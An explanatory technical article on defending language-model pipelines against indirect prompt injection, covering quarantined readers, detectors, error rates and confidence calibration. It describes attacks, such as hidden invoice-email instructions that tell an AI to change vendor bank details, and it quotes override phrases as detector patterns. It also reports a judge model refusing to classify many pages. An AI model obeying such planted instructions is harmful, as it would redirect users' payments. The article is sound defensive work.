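# Confidence floors and injection flags for quarantined content in language-model pipelines

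## Why pipelines quarantine text from outside

A large language model (LLM) writes by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text before it. Developers build these models into assistants that read web pages, emails and documents, and that can also send messages, edit records or start payments. The steps from receiving a text to taking such an action form a pipeline, with some steps done by models and the rest by ordinary software. Much of what enters the pipeline is untrusted content, meaning text from a source that neither the user nor the system's operator controls. A typical example is email sent to an invoice inbox, which anyone who knows the address can write to.

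In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in untrusted content so that a model reading the content will obey them. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept and demonstrated it on real products. For instance, the chat sidebar in Microsoft's browser could read the open page, and instructions hidden from human visitors were enough to affect the model. The paper also lists email as a delivery route. The attacker is a third party who never interacts directly with the assistant, and the US standards institute NIST (2025) points out that the victim is often the assistant's user.

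Operators can use two controls to decide whether such text, or an answer drawn from it, continues through the pipeline. An injection flag is a yes-or-no verdict on whether the text looks like an attack. A confidence floor is the lowest confidence at which the pipeline accepts an extracted answer. Both names are descriptive, and the terms used in the research literature are mostly detection thresholds, selective prediction and abstention.

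### Why the model cannot sort it out by itself

Databases once had a similar problem. An attacker could type SQL, the language of database queries, into a web form, and the database would run it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's input separately so that the database never interprets the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that no such fix exists for language models, because a model only predicts the next token from the text so far. He therefore describes an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy", after the security term for a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into misusing its powers. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection.

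Chat formats use role tags to mark where each piece of text comes from: system for the operator's standing instructions, user for the person's messages, and tool for output such as search results or emails. Developers also train models to rank these roles, with tool output at the bottom. How much the marking achieves is an empirical question.

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, tested how the delivery of conflicting instructions affects which one a model follows. They kept the wording fixed, changed only how the instructions reached the model, and scored almost 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models. When two conflicting instructions were in one message, models followed the first in 72 to 95% of the replies that followed either, depending on the model and on whether it reasoned before answering. When the same instructions were in separate messages,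 the share fell to between 23 and 63%. Whether a rule such as "whatever comes first has authority" holds therefore depends on where one message ends and the next begins. Placing an instruction in the system role also gave it little protection. When an operator's instruction came first in the system message and conflicted with a later one, every Qwen model mostly followed the later one, while OpenAI's two gpt-oss models mostly followed the operator's when they followed either. In one trial, five sources each asked for a different style of capitalisation, and Qwen3-8B adopted the one returned by a tool. A keyword search found that models mentioned a conflict in at most 2.92% of replies.

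These were short, synthetic instructions, and the results may not carry over to the largest commercial models. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) investigated the mechanism in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to recognise which role tag surrounds a piece of text. They used identical web text under every tag, so the probes could learn only the trace that the tag leaves. Then they took the words of real users from 200 conversations and wrapped them in tool tags. Across four models, the probes still gave "user" a probability of 76 to 88%, and "tool" never got above 20%. Inside the model, text that sounds like a user's request looks much like a real one, even when it is tagged as tool output. This affected behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the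 injected command registered least as user text and 70% when it registered most.

Tags do seem to have some effect. In experiments by Laddha and colleagues, gpt-oss followed an operator's policy sent last in about 88% of conflicts when the policy carried the real developer role, compared with 54 to 63% when the same words were labelled inside a user message. The tag seems to work as one piece of evidence among several, and an attacker controls most of the others. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly describes delimiters, role labels and warnings as useful engineering that does "not create a hard security boundary".

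### A supplier's email

Take an assistant that handles invoices for a small company. A supplier writes to ask for 4,180 euros by the end of November. The acting model, the one that holds the tools and carries out the user's task, does not open the email. A quarantined reader, a second model without tools, reads it and returns four fields:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Amount | 4,180.00 euros |
| Due date | 30 November 2026 |
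| Confidence | 0.94 |
| Injection suspected | no |

The email could also contain text hidden from human readers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, from October 2026, describes a case reported by the security firm Barracuda in which a hidden block in an invoice email instructed the AI summarising it to add a fake priority action changing the vendor's payment details. Barracuda did not give figures for how common this is. An acting model that read the whole email would process this instruction while able to edit supplier records. The quarantined reader cannot edit those records, and the record it produces has no field for bank details.

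The attacker can still influence the record itself. A hijacked reader might return 41,800 euros with a confidence of 0.99 and write "no" under "injection suspected", because the same model fills in all four fields after reading the same email. A pipeline can therefore take its flag from a separate detector that scans the email before the reader does. The detector also has to process hostile text, but the attacker then has to fool two systems.

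### Three arrangements under one name

Quarantining untrusted content means keeping it away from the model that can take actions. Builders use the word for different arrangements, and it helps to distinguish them.

The pipeline may withhold the text from the model's context, in which case the supplier's invoice goes unpaid until somebody notices. It may instead isolate the reader, as in the example, which preserves the information but lets the attacker influence the answer. It may also hold the email for a person in the accounts department. Barracuda recommends human approval for payments and changes of vendor details, which seems hard to argue with for large sums. Approval is weaker as a general remedy because people may not check carefully. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, expects users to click "OK" on everything as fast as they can, and Beurer-Kellner,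 Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions.

A flag need not lead to any of these. *Untrusted Content Isolation*, part of the documentation for a software agent called Zeph, describes 17 text patterns used to flag suspicious content. Zeph still puts the flagged text into the main model's context, with a warning in front, because honest security documents contain the same phrases. It does keep flagged text out of the index that the agent searches for long-term memories. Zeph also offers an isolated reader as a separate option. This reader is off by default, and its use depends on where the text came from, not on whether a pattern matched. If the call to the reader fails, the original text passes to the main model with its warnings. Flagging a text is therefore separate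 from quarantining it, and a design has to specify how one leads to the other.

### The dual-LLM pattern

The isolated reader comes from the dual-LLM pattern, which the programmer Willison proposed on his blog in April 2023. A privileged LLM takes requests from the user and can call tools, but it never sees untrusted content. A quarantined LLM reads untrusted content and has no tools, and the designer assumes that it may "go rogue at any moment". A controller, which is ordinary software, sits between them. When the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the controller fetches the email and stores it as, for example, VAR1. The privileged LLM requests a summary of VAR1, the controller has the quarantined LLM write one and stores it as VAR2, and the privileged LLM orders the display of VAR2 without having read it. Willison allows one exception, which is that output that software can verify,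 such as a choice from a fixed set of categories, may go directly to the privileged LLM. An amount and a date in a fixed format fit this exception fairly well, but a free-text summary does not. Zeph's optional reader is a looser design by this standard because it passes on extracted facts as text after another scan for patterns, although its documentation uses the same name for it.

Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants more complicated to build and less pleasant to use, but it can provide guarantees that no detector can. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) argue in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* that inspecting content for attacks is an arms race that "guarantees nothing", whereas sorting data by its source lets a designer prove things about what the attacker can influence. If they are right, the value of flags is open to question.

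Isolation can reduce how many tasks a system completes. Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that develops the dual-LLM pattern further, completes about half as many tasks on a banking benchmark when its policy checks are on. Isolation also limits only which actions an attacker can trigger, so the attacker can still manipulate the content of the answer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss an assistant that searches for invoices by sending each file to its own isolated model, which may return only yes or no. At worst, a malicious file is mistaken for an invoice. This is harmless enough in their setting, since the attacker could have planted a real invoice instead. In the supplier example, the equivalent is a wrong amount being passed on for payment, so a further check is desirable.

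### What each control is about

The injection flag concerns whether the incoming text contains an instruction aimed at the model, while the confidence floor concerns whether the reader's answer, such as 4,180 euros, is correct. A confidence of 0.94 helps judge the answer only if the reader's answers at that level are right about 94 times in 100, a property known as calibration.

The confidence floor and the injection flag catch different problems. An email that quotes one total in the text and another in the attachment may be innocent, so the flag should stay down, but the reader's confidence should be low enough for the floor to stop the answer. An email with a correct invoice and a hidden instruction about bank details may yield the right amount with a confidence of 0.97. That passes the floor, and only the flag gives a reason to stop. A pipeline that combines both numbers into a single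 "trust score" can't distinguish these cases or determine what to do next, since asking the supplier to confirm the total makes sense in the first case but is a poor idea in the second.

The injection flag covers only instructions aimed at the model. Business emails are full of instructions to people, such as "please pay by Friday" or "please confirm receipt", and a detector that reacts to every imperative would stop most of the inbox. Neither the flag nor the confidence floor checks whether the supplier is genuine. If a forged invoice contains no injection and the reader extracts the amount correctly, it should pass both controls. Catching it requires comparing it with the purchase order.

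### Counting a detector's errors

Most detectors give each text an attack score, which is higher the more the text resembles an injection. The pipeline flags the text when its score reaches a chosen value, called the flag threshold. Suppose a company screens 1,020 emails, 20 of which contain an injection.

| Attack score | Injected emails | Harmless emails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 14 | 20 |
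| 0.5 to just under 0.8 | 4 | 60 |
| Under 0.5 | 2 | 920 |
| Total | 20 | 1,000 |

With the threshold at 0.8, the detector flags 34 emails. It catches 14 of the 20 injected emails, a catch rate of 70% (papers call this the true-positive rate or recall). It also flags 20 of the 1,000 harmless emails, a false-alarm rate of 2% (the false-positive rate). Precision, the share of flagged emails that contain an injection, is 14 out of 34, or about 41%. Most flags are wrong despite the 2% false-alarm rate because harmless emails outnumber injected ones fifty to one, and 2% of 1,000 is more than 70% of 20. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raises the catch rate to 90%, but it also raises the false-alarm rate to 8% and reduces precision to 18%.

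To get a figure that does not depend on the threshold, researchers often use AUROC, the area under the curve that plots catch rate against false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item, with a tie counting as half. The table contains 20 × 1,000 = 20,000 such pairs. If emails in the same band count as tied, the injected email scores higher in 17,400 pairs and ties in 2,360, which gives (17,400 + 1,180) / 20,000, or about 0.93. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. However, an operator has to run the detector at one threshold, and two detectors with an AUROC of 0.93 can catch very different shares of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 2%.

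## How an injection flag is computed

The pipeline computes the flag on the supplier's email in five steps. It cleans the text, splits it into pieces short enough for the detector, gets an attack score for each piece, combines the scores, and compares the result with the flag threshold. Most research is about the scoring, but the other steps can make a good detector flag nearly everything.

### From raw text to a single score

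The source code of the Zeph agent's filter is published in *zeph_sanitizer/lib.rs* (Andrei G, 2026). Before scanning a text, the filter cuts it to 65,536 bytes and strips null bytes and other invisible control characters, which could otherwise break up a word that signals an attack. The main model also gets the shortened text, so nothing beyond the cut reaches it. Most of the fifteen published detectors compared in *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) also dropped whatever exceeded their input limit. If the model behind such a detector reads the whole email, an attacker can put the instruction past that limit.

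The detector should also receive the text in the same form as the model. A browser agent can receive a web page as HTML, simpler Markdown text, an accessibility tree (the outline that screen readers use) or a screenshot. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *BrowseSafe++* that converting a page between forms may remove or alter an injection. The form also affects the score. When Liu removed the field names from structured tool outputs, the false-alarm rate of one detector, PIGuard, fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, with almost no change in its catch rate.

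Many detectors accept at most 512 tokens, which is a few hundred words. The documentation for Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* recommends splitting longer texts into segments and scanning them in parallel. Splitting can divide an injected sentence into two halves that each look harmless, so some developers use overlapping windows. Sheltron, a 2026 detector, scans 1,024 tokens at a time and starts a new window every 768 tokens.

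The pipeline then usually takes the highest window score as the score of the whole text. Suppose an email has ten windows, one scoring 0.95 and the other nine scoring 0.02 each. The maximum is 0.95, while the average is 0.11. If the pipeline used the average, an attacker could hide an instruction by surrounding it with pages of harmless text.

### What the maximum does to the error rates

Taking the maximum makes false alarms more likely for longer texts, because a harmless text passes only if every one of its windows stays below the threshold. If each window has a false-alarm rate of p and the windows are independent, a harmless text with N windows is flagged with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. At p = 1%, that probability is 3.9% for an email of four windows and 63% for a contract of a hundred.

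Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Defusing Explosive Prompts* by running their own detector, DeFuse, on harmless email text of different lengths with the threshold fixed at 0.5. DeFuse scores 15 words at a time and starts a new window every five words. The last column below shows the formula's prediction for p = 2%.

| Words | Windows | Measured false-alarm rate | Predicted for p = 2% |
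|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 6.4% | 4.0% |
| 100 | 18 | 30.6% | 30.5% |
| 500 | 98 | 85.6% | 86.2% |
| 1,000 | 198 | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| 2,000 | 398 | 100% | over 99.9% |

The fit is surprisingly close from 100 words upwards, given that neighbouring windows share most of their words. DeFuse still ranked injected texts above harmless ones almost perfectly at every length, with an AUROC of 0.9978 even at 2,000 words, but the threshold failed. To keep the false-alarm rate of a whole text at α, each of its N windows needs a rate of 1 − (1 − α)^(1/N). For a 1% rate on a 2,000-word text, that is about one false alarm in 40,000 windows.

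Taking the maximum also inflates the catch rate a little. Suppose an email has 20 windows. One contains an injection that the detector catches 70% of the time, and each of the others has a 1% false-alarm rate. The chance of a flag is 1 − 0.3 × 0.99^19, or about 75%. In the extra 5 percentage points, the detector misses the injection but flags a harmless window, and a person who looks at that window will find nothing wrong with it.

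Larger windows give the detector fewer chances to raise a false alarm, but an injected sentence makes up a smaller share of each window. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on long documents such as papers and email threads. For most detectors, larger segments led to more misses and fewer false alarms.

### Rules and patterns

The detectors that need the least computation are lists of text patterns. A pattern can match many variants of a phrase, such as "ignore all instructions" and "ignore all previous instructions". Each pattern in Zeph has a name, such as "role_override" or "base64_payload" (Base64 is an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits). For every match, the code records the pattern's name, the matching words and their position, so a person can see why the text was flagged. The code doesn't compute an attack score, because a single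 match is enough to raise the flag.

An attacker who knows the list of patterns can reword an injection to avoid every phrase on it, and anyone can read the list if the software is open source. Pipelines therefore tend to pair patterns with a trained detector. The browser agent whose traffic supplied most of the injections for Chen and colleagues uses 25 patterns and a language-model classifier. In Zeph, the patterns also serve as a backup when the optional classifier fails or takes longer than five seconds.

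It is less clear how much patterns add to a trained detector. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) wrote signals for specific tricks, such as imitating a system prompt or giving the model a new role, and combined them with trained classifiers. The gains were modest and appeared only in some settings. Trained language models did best overall, although a simple word-based classifier was unexpectedly competitive on one of the harder test sets.

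### Small trained classifiers

Most dedicated detectors are small pretrained language models, often Microsoft's DeBERTa, that developers have fine-tuned on texts labelled harmless or injected. The model's last layer produces a number for each text, called a logit, and the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−logit)) converts it into a score between 0 and 1. A logit of 2 becomes 0.88, and a logit of −2 becomes 0.12. The score looks like a probability, but the formula doesn't ensure that it is calibrated.

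ProtectAI's detector and PIGuard each have 184 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Meta's two Prompt Guard 2 models have 71 million and 279 million by Liu's count. Classifiers of this size are fast. Szczepaniak and colleagues measured 31 milliseconds per document for Prompt Guard 2 and 43 for PIGuard on an Apple M4 Max, though half of their documents had 37 words or fewer. DeFuse, which uses word vectors and a linear classifier instead of a full language model, took about one millisecond. They built DeFuse for one family of attacks, instructions that take effect only after a trigger, such as the user saying "thanks".

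Such a classifier's labels determine what it detects. According to the model card for Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, the model labels a text malicious only if the text explicitly attempts to override earlier instructions. The first version also had an "injection" label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions unintentionally, but Meta dropped it as "too broad to be useful". A hidden note that asks the assistant to include new bank details in its summary is an indirect prompt injection, but it may fall outside what Prompt Guard 2 is meant to detect if it doesn't mention previous instructions.

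Classifiers in this family typically do well only on texts that resemble their training data. PIGuard's developers trained it on complete emails, tables and code answers from the BIPIA benchmark. Liu found that, at a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 95.1% of BIPIA's attacks but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. ProtectAI's second version instead often flags ordinary tool outputs as injections.

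A classifier can also learn the wrong thing. If the injected pages in the training data come mostly from forums and the harmless ones from news sites, recognising forums is enough to score well. Chen and colleagues trained their detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, on pairs to prevent this. Each pair consists of an attacked page x⁺ and a copy x⁻ of the same page without the injection, and training minimises

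½ [BCE(f(x⁺), 1) + BCE(f(x⁻), 0)] + λ · softplus(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻)).

Here f is the detector's logit. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a standard penalty that grows as a score moves further from the correct label. The last term, weighted by λ, penalises the detector unless the attacked page scores higher than its clean copy by at least the margin m. Because the two pages differ only in the injection, the detector cannot use topic or layout to tell them apart. The text version of the detector flagged between 1.35 and 7.40% of harmless pages, depending on whether it read HTML, Markdown or an accessibility tree. However, the test pages came from the same collection as the training pages, which PIGuard's results suggest is a considerable advantage.

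### PromptShield and the case for few false alarms

Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) argue in *PromptShield* that developers should judge detectors by their catch rate at very low false-alarm rates, because harmless traffic vastly outnumbers attacks. They doubt that any model provider would be enthusiastic about a detector that wrongly blocks 3% of harmless use. On their data, Meta's first Prompt Guard flagged 2.9% of harmless texts at its standard threshold and caught 22.8% of the injections.

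They trained their own detector on 20,000 English texts, about half of them injected. The harmless half mixes chatbot requests with application requests, in which a program joins its own instruction to outside data. All the chatbot requests count as harmless, since users are unlikely to attack themselves. For the injected half, they planted instructions in application requests in four ways. Some instructions just follow the data, some tell the model to ignore what came before, some come after a fake answer that makes the original task look finished, and some combine the last two methods. They also added attacks written for HackAPrompt, a public hacking competition.

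The test used about 24,000 texts from other datasets, with different wording for the phrases that introduce the injected instruction. The table shows the share of injections caught at each false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | PromptShield (8 billion parameters) | PromptShield (184 million) | First Prompt Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.8% | 43.2% | 12.8% |
| 0.5% | 87.8% | 40.5% | 12.4% |
| 0.1% | 65.3% | 31.5% | 9.4% |
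| 0.05% | 47.5% | none | 1.5% |

The entry "none" means that no usable threshold brought the smaller model's false alarms that low. The large version's catch rate halves between the first row and the last, which its AUROC of 0.998 does not show. Ranking detectors by AUROC can even put them in the wrong order. The first Prompt Guard had a higher AUROC than InjecGuard (0.874 against 0.765) but caught fewer injections at a 1% false-alarm rate. For the company with 20 injected and 1,000 harmless emails, moving the large version from a 1% to a 0.1% false-alarm rate would reduce false alarms from about ten to about one, but the detector would miss about six more attacks.

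These figures probably overstate performance somewhat. Jacob and colleagues set the thresholds on the same texts they tested on, and they acknowledge that they should have used separate ones. The training and test injections also follow the same four schemes, and the benchmark leaves out tool calls and attacks optimised against the detector. These limitations do not affect the argument for low false-alarm rates, and later comparisons, including Liu's, also report catch rates at a 1% false-alarm rate.

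### A general model as judge

The large PromptShield model is a general language model fine-tuned to reply 1 for an injection and 0 for none. A judge is an ordinary model without this fine-tuning. The pipeline gives it the text and asks whether the text contains an injection.

A threshold cannot be adjusted on a plain yes or no, so the pipeline can compute a score from the model's token probabilities instead. Before a model writes its first token, it assigns a probability to every token it could write. Liu added up the probabilities of the different spellings of "Yes", did the same for "No", and divided the "Yes" total by the sum of both totals to get the attack score. If the "Yes" spellings total 0.36 and the "No" spellings total 0.54, the score is 0.36 / 0.90 = 0.40. The remaining 0.10 belongs to other tokens and is ignored. This method requires access to the token probabilities, which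 operators always have when they run the model on their own hardware.

A judge needs no training data, and changing its definition of an injection only requires rewriting its prompt. It also costs more and tends to flag harmless content. When Chen and colleagues had current commercial models classify web pages, GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score among them but flagged 14 to 15% of the harmless pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4 to 5% of the harmless pages but missed more attacks, roughly a fifth of those in HTML, as estimated from its accuracy.

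The judge sometimes gives no verdict. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to answer for 25 to 30% of the pages. Its false-alarm rate was 6.5% on the HTML pages it did answer, but counting each refusal as a flag raises this to 23.6%. Jacob and colleagues chose the opposite rule for PromptShield, counting any reply other than 1 or 0 as harmless. That rule seems risky because an injection that merely confuses the judge would pass.

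### Judges that see the user's request

Whether an instruction is suspicious often depends on what the user wanted. "Forward this to the accounts team" in an email is an attack if the user asked for a summary, but perhaps not if the user asked the assistant to do whatever the email requests. Some judges therefore read the user's request alongside the untrusted content. Liu gave each judge one request and one tool output and asked whether the output contained an attempt to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the judges caught 54 to 78% of the injections, fewer than the best dedicated classifier, a much smaller model.

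OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, a guardrail for developers, applies this principle to each tool call before it runs and to what the tool returns. If a user asks about the weather in Tokyo and the assistant tries to send a wire transfer, the guardrail stops the transfer. It also stops a weather report that contains the user's bank balance, even though no one has placed an instruction there, because it measures something closer to irrelevance than to injection.

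The default model took a median of about 1.5 seconds per check, and the slowest models took nearly six. On a test set of 1,000 synthetic conversations made by OpenAI, the default model caught 98.6% of the bad cases at a 1% false-alarm rate. These cases may be easy, since the published example has an assistant opening the user's bank accounts to schedule a meeting. The smallest model, gpt-4.1-nano, had an AUROC of 0.943 but caught none of the bad cases at that false-alarm rate. Tied scores are a likely cause, because if a judge gives its top score to more than 1% of the harmless cases, every threshold that flags anything produces too many false alarms.

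The question in a judge's prompt also limits which attacks the judge can find. The question in Liu's prompt was about actions, and one judge caught most of the attacks involving code but only 1% of those meant to change how the assistant answered. Adding the request to the input of Sheltron, a small classifier, raised its AUROC on AgentDojo from 0.86 to 0.91 but lowered its catch rate at 1% false alarms from 20.1% to 9.0%. Sheltron's documentation does not describe this use, so the model may not have been trained on such inputs.

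### Known-answer tests

A known-answer test detects injections by relying on a model's susceptibility to them. The pipeline tells a test model to repeat a secret word and then shows it the untrusted text. If the reply lacks the word, something in the text has displaced the instruction, and the pipeline raises the flag. The test gives a yes-or-no result rather than a score and requires one model call per text.

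DataSentinel, a detector from 2025, develops this idea. Its creators fine-tuned the test model in what Liu describes as a minimax game, in which one side looks for injections that get past the test and the other adapts the model to catch them. An attacker can get past the basic test with an injection that lets the model repeat the word first. The basic test should also have difficulty detecting the dormant instructions that Szczepaniak and colleagues studied, because these instructions give the model nothing to do until the trigger comes.

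### A flag that the reader sets itself

Filling in the "injection suspected" field in the supplier example takes almost no extra computation, because the reader is already processing the email. However, a hijacked reader can write "no", so this flag tends to fail when the attack succeeds. A separate detector can still catch an attack that hijacks the reader, though it can also miss one that the reader resists.

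There is little direct evidence on how well such flags perform. The closest comes from Chen and colleagues, who had the same models classify pages and carry out tasks on them. Some models detected an injection when asked to look for one but still followed it during the task. A reader may therefore miss a hidden instruction while extracting an invoice total, even if it could detect the instruction when asked only to look for one. The earlier finding that models rarely mention conflicting instructions also suggests that a reader may miss injections, although nobody had asked those models to report conflicts. It seems sensible to stop when the reader answers "yes" and to draw no conclusion when it answers "no".

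An operator who runs the reader on their own hardware can also take the warning from the model's internal activations instead of its written answer. PIShield runs a small classifier on the activations of an eight-billion-parameter model. Szczepaniak and colleagues measured 139 milliseconds per document when the model runs only for this check, and about 0.6 milliseconds when the pipeline is already running it.

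### Reading a score on its scale

Products report attack scores on different scales, so a score such as 0.7 or 30 means little unless the scale is given. OpenAI's guardrail returns a "confidence" from 0 to 1 and triggers when that value reaches a minimum set by the developer, 0.7 in the example configuration. This confidence is easy to confuse with the kind that a confidence floor checks. A guardrail confidence of 0.94 means strong suspicion of an attack and stops the pipeline, while a reader's confidence of 0.94 in an invoice total is a reason to let the answer through.

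Cloudflare's *Prompt injection detection* scores prompts before they reach a company's application, using a scale from 1 to 99 on which a lower score is more suspicious. Its example rules block or challenge prompts that score below a chosen value. An operator with too many false alarms should therefore lower the threshold on Cloudflare's scale but raise it on OpenAI's.

| Product | Range | More suspicious | Example thresholds |
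|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 to 1 | higher | 0.7 or more |
| Cloudflare | 1 to 99 | lower | below 20, 30 or 50 |
| Zeph, by Andrei G | 0 to 1 | higher | 0.5 (soft), 0.8 (hard) |

Zeph's optional classifier has two thresholds. If a text scores at least 0.5 but less than 0.8, it counts as suspicious and Zeph logs a warning. At 0.8 or more, the verdict is "blocked" in "block" mode but still only "suspicious" in the default "warn" mode, so a score of 0.97 gets the same verdict as one of 0.55. Andrei G explains in a code comment that warn mode is the safe choice for tool outputs, where the classifier raises many false alarms. A developer can also add a second model that checks whether the flagged text contains an instruction and, if so, whether the instruction fits the user's task. If the second model finds no instruction, or is at least 70% confident that the instruction fits, Zeph changes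 the verdict back to "clean".

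## How a confidence floor decides which answers pass

In the supplier example, the quarantined reader returned a total of 4,180 euros with a confidence of 0.94. The pipeline passes that total to the acting model if the floor is 0.90 but withholds it if the floor is 0.95. The comparison takes one line of code, and most of the work goes into getting confidence scores that track how often the reader is right and choosing a floor that suits how serious a mistake would be.

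### Where the number comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the reader model for one. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows a model a question and its earlier answer, and the model picks one of ten classes, from "No chance" (0.0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). Asking works with any model. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, argues that agents built on commercial interfaces often have no practical alternative, because most of these interfaces hide token probabilities and repeated sampling gets expensive over many steps. A single number doesn't show why the model is unsure, so Matsnev has agents give separate numbers for confidence in the chosen action and doubt about whether the request is complete.

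Where token probabilities are available, the pipeline can use those instead. The reader writes "4,180.00" as several tokens, each with a probability. The usual score averages the logarithms of these probabilities, which amounts to taking their geometric mean. Suppose the total takes five tokens, four with a probability of 0.99 and one, the "180", with 0.70. The geometric mean is 0.92, although nearly all the doubt is about the token that matters. Goh and Mueller (2026), in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, add that such scores can fail to account for the fact that the same value can often be written in several ways. They considered token probabilities for their own scoring method and found them too overconfident and noisy.

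A third source is agreement between repeated samples. The pipeline has the reader extract the total ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how often the most common answer appears. In *CATWAY*, Derner (2026) used this method for a gate that decides whether a robot should carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse. The ten samples were unanimous on 74 to 98% of the items, depending on the model and its settings, so most items got the same top score. Agreement also can't expose a mistake that the reader makes every time, because a reader that always picks the subtotal still gets ten out of ten.

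The pipeline can also have a second model check the first. Goh and Mueller, of the software company Cleanlab, built a scorer called CONSTRUCT that sends the document and the extracted record to a checking model five times in parallel, with different prompts. Depending on the prompt, the model scores the whole record, scores each field, or lists the fields that look wrong. CONSTRUCT gives the listed fields 0.1 and the rest 0.9. In their example, an invoice for $1,530.00 dated 12 February 2024 yields a record with a total of 1530.50 and a date of 31 February. The total scores 0.16 and the date 0.03, while the vendor and the currency score 0.99 and 0.98, so a reviewer can quickly see which fields to check.

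CONSTRUCT combines the field scores into a score for the record using a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lowest value. The harmonic mean of these four scores is about 0.10, while their ordinary average is 0.54. The record's final score, which also includes the direct judgements of the whole record, was 0.18. Goh and Mueller report that CONSTRUCT finds errors better than existing techniques on a benchmark they assembled themselves.

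### Calibration and ranking

For every confidence c, calibration requires that

P(right | confidence = c) = c.

To check this, the operator needs answers that someone has determined to be right or wrong. Suppose the accounts department checks 1,000 totals from the reader, which outputs only three confidence values.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 800 | 672 | 84% |
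| 0.80 | 150 | 90 | 60% |
| 0.50 | 50 | 20 | 40% |

The standard summary is expected calibration error (ECE). It groups the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and share right in each bin, and weights each gap by the bin's size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |right_b − conf_b|.

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. For the table, this gives 0.80 × 0.11 + 0.15 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.10, or about 0.12. The reader is overconfident in every row, but its confidence scores still rank the answers usefully, since answers with higher confidence are right more often. The AUROC, computed here on right and wrong answers instead of attacks and harmless texts, is 0.64.

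A perfectly calibrated reader can still fail to rank right answers above wrong ones. The reader in the table is right 78.2% of the time overall. If it assigned a confidence of 0.782 to every answer, its ECE would be zero and its AUROC 0.5, and any floor would pass either everything or nothing. The Brier score reflects both calibration and ranking. It is the average of (c − y)², where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. The reader scores 0.172 and the constant 0.782 scores 0.170, so by this measure the reader's overconfidence cancels out the benefit of its ranking.

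The table shows confidence that is too high but still informative, a pattern that is common in the literature. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes model-reported confidence this way and uses it only as one input to a separate estimate of the error probability, alongside others such as the age and source of the information. Confidence may also fail to rank answers by how likely they are to be correct. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Pooling all the steps also hid overconfidence that appeared late in a run. Reading one invoice is a much shorter task, so this result may be too pessimistic for it, but an operator should probably check the ranking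 before relying on it.

### Recalibration on labelled answers

An operator can correct overconfidence with labelled answers that were not used to build the reader. Recalibration uses these answers to learn a function that turns the raw confidence, c, into a better estimate of the probability of being right. Two of the three common methods work on the log odds, ln(c / (1 − c)).

Temperature scaling divides the log odds by a single number T. With T = 2, a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.81 and 0.80 becomes 0.67. No value of T changes a confidence of 0.50, although in the table those answers are right only 40% of the time. Platt scaling multiplies the score by one fitted number and adds another, then converts the result into a probability with the logistic formula that detectors use. The added number lets it change 0.50 as well. Isotonic regression fits any function that never decreases, usually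 a staircase. For the table's data, it would replace 0.95, 0.80 and 0.50 with the observed 0.84, 0.60 and 0.40, which lowers the Brier score to 0.156. Because isotonic regression is so flexible, it can more easily fit noise. For example, the 40% in the bottom row comes from 50 answers and has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues fitted Platt scaling, a bounded form of isotonic regression and beta calibration, and chose among them by their performance on data not used in the fitting. Derner fitted a single logistic regression to several sources at once. Combining the ten-sample vote with the language model's own ratings of ambiguity, feasibility and risk gave a Brier score of 0.165 in cross-validation, compared with 0.189 for the vote and 0.190 for stated probabilities, each after recalibration. (Derner sums the score over four possible outcomes, so these figures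 aren't comparable with the invoice example.) The fit used 432 labelled instructions, which an accounts department could plausibly collect in a few weeks.

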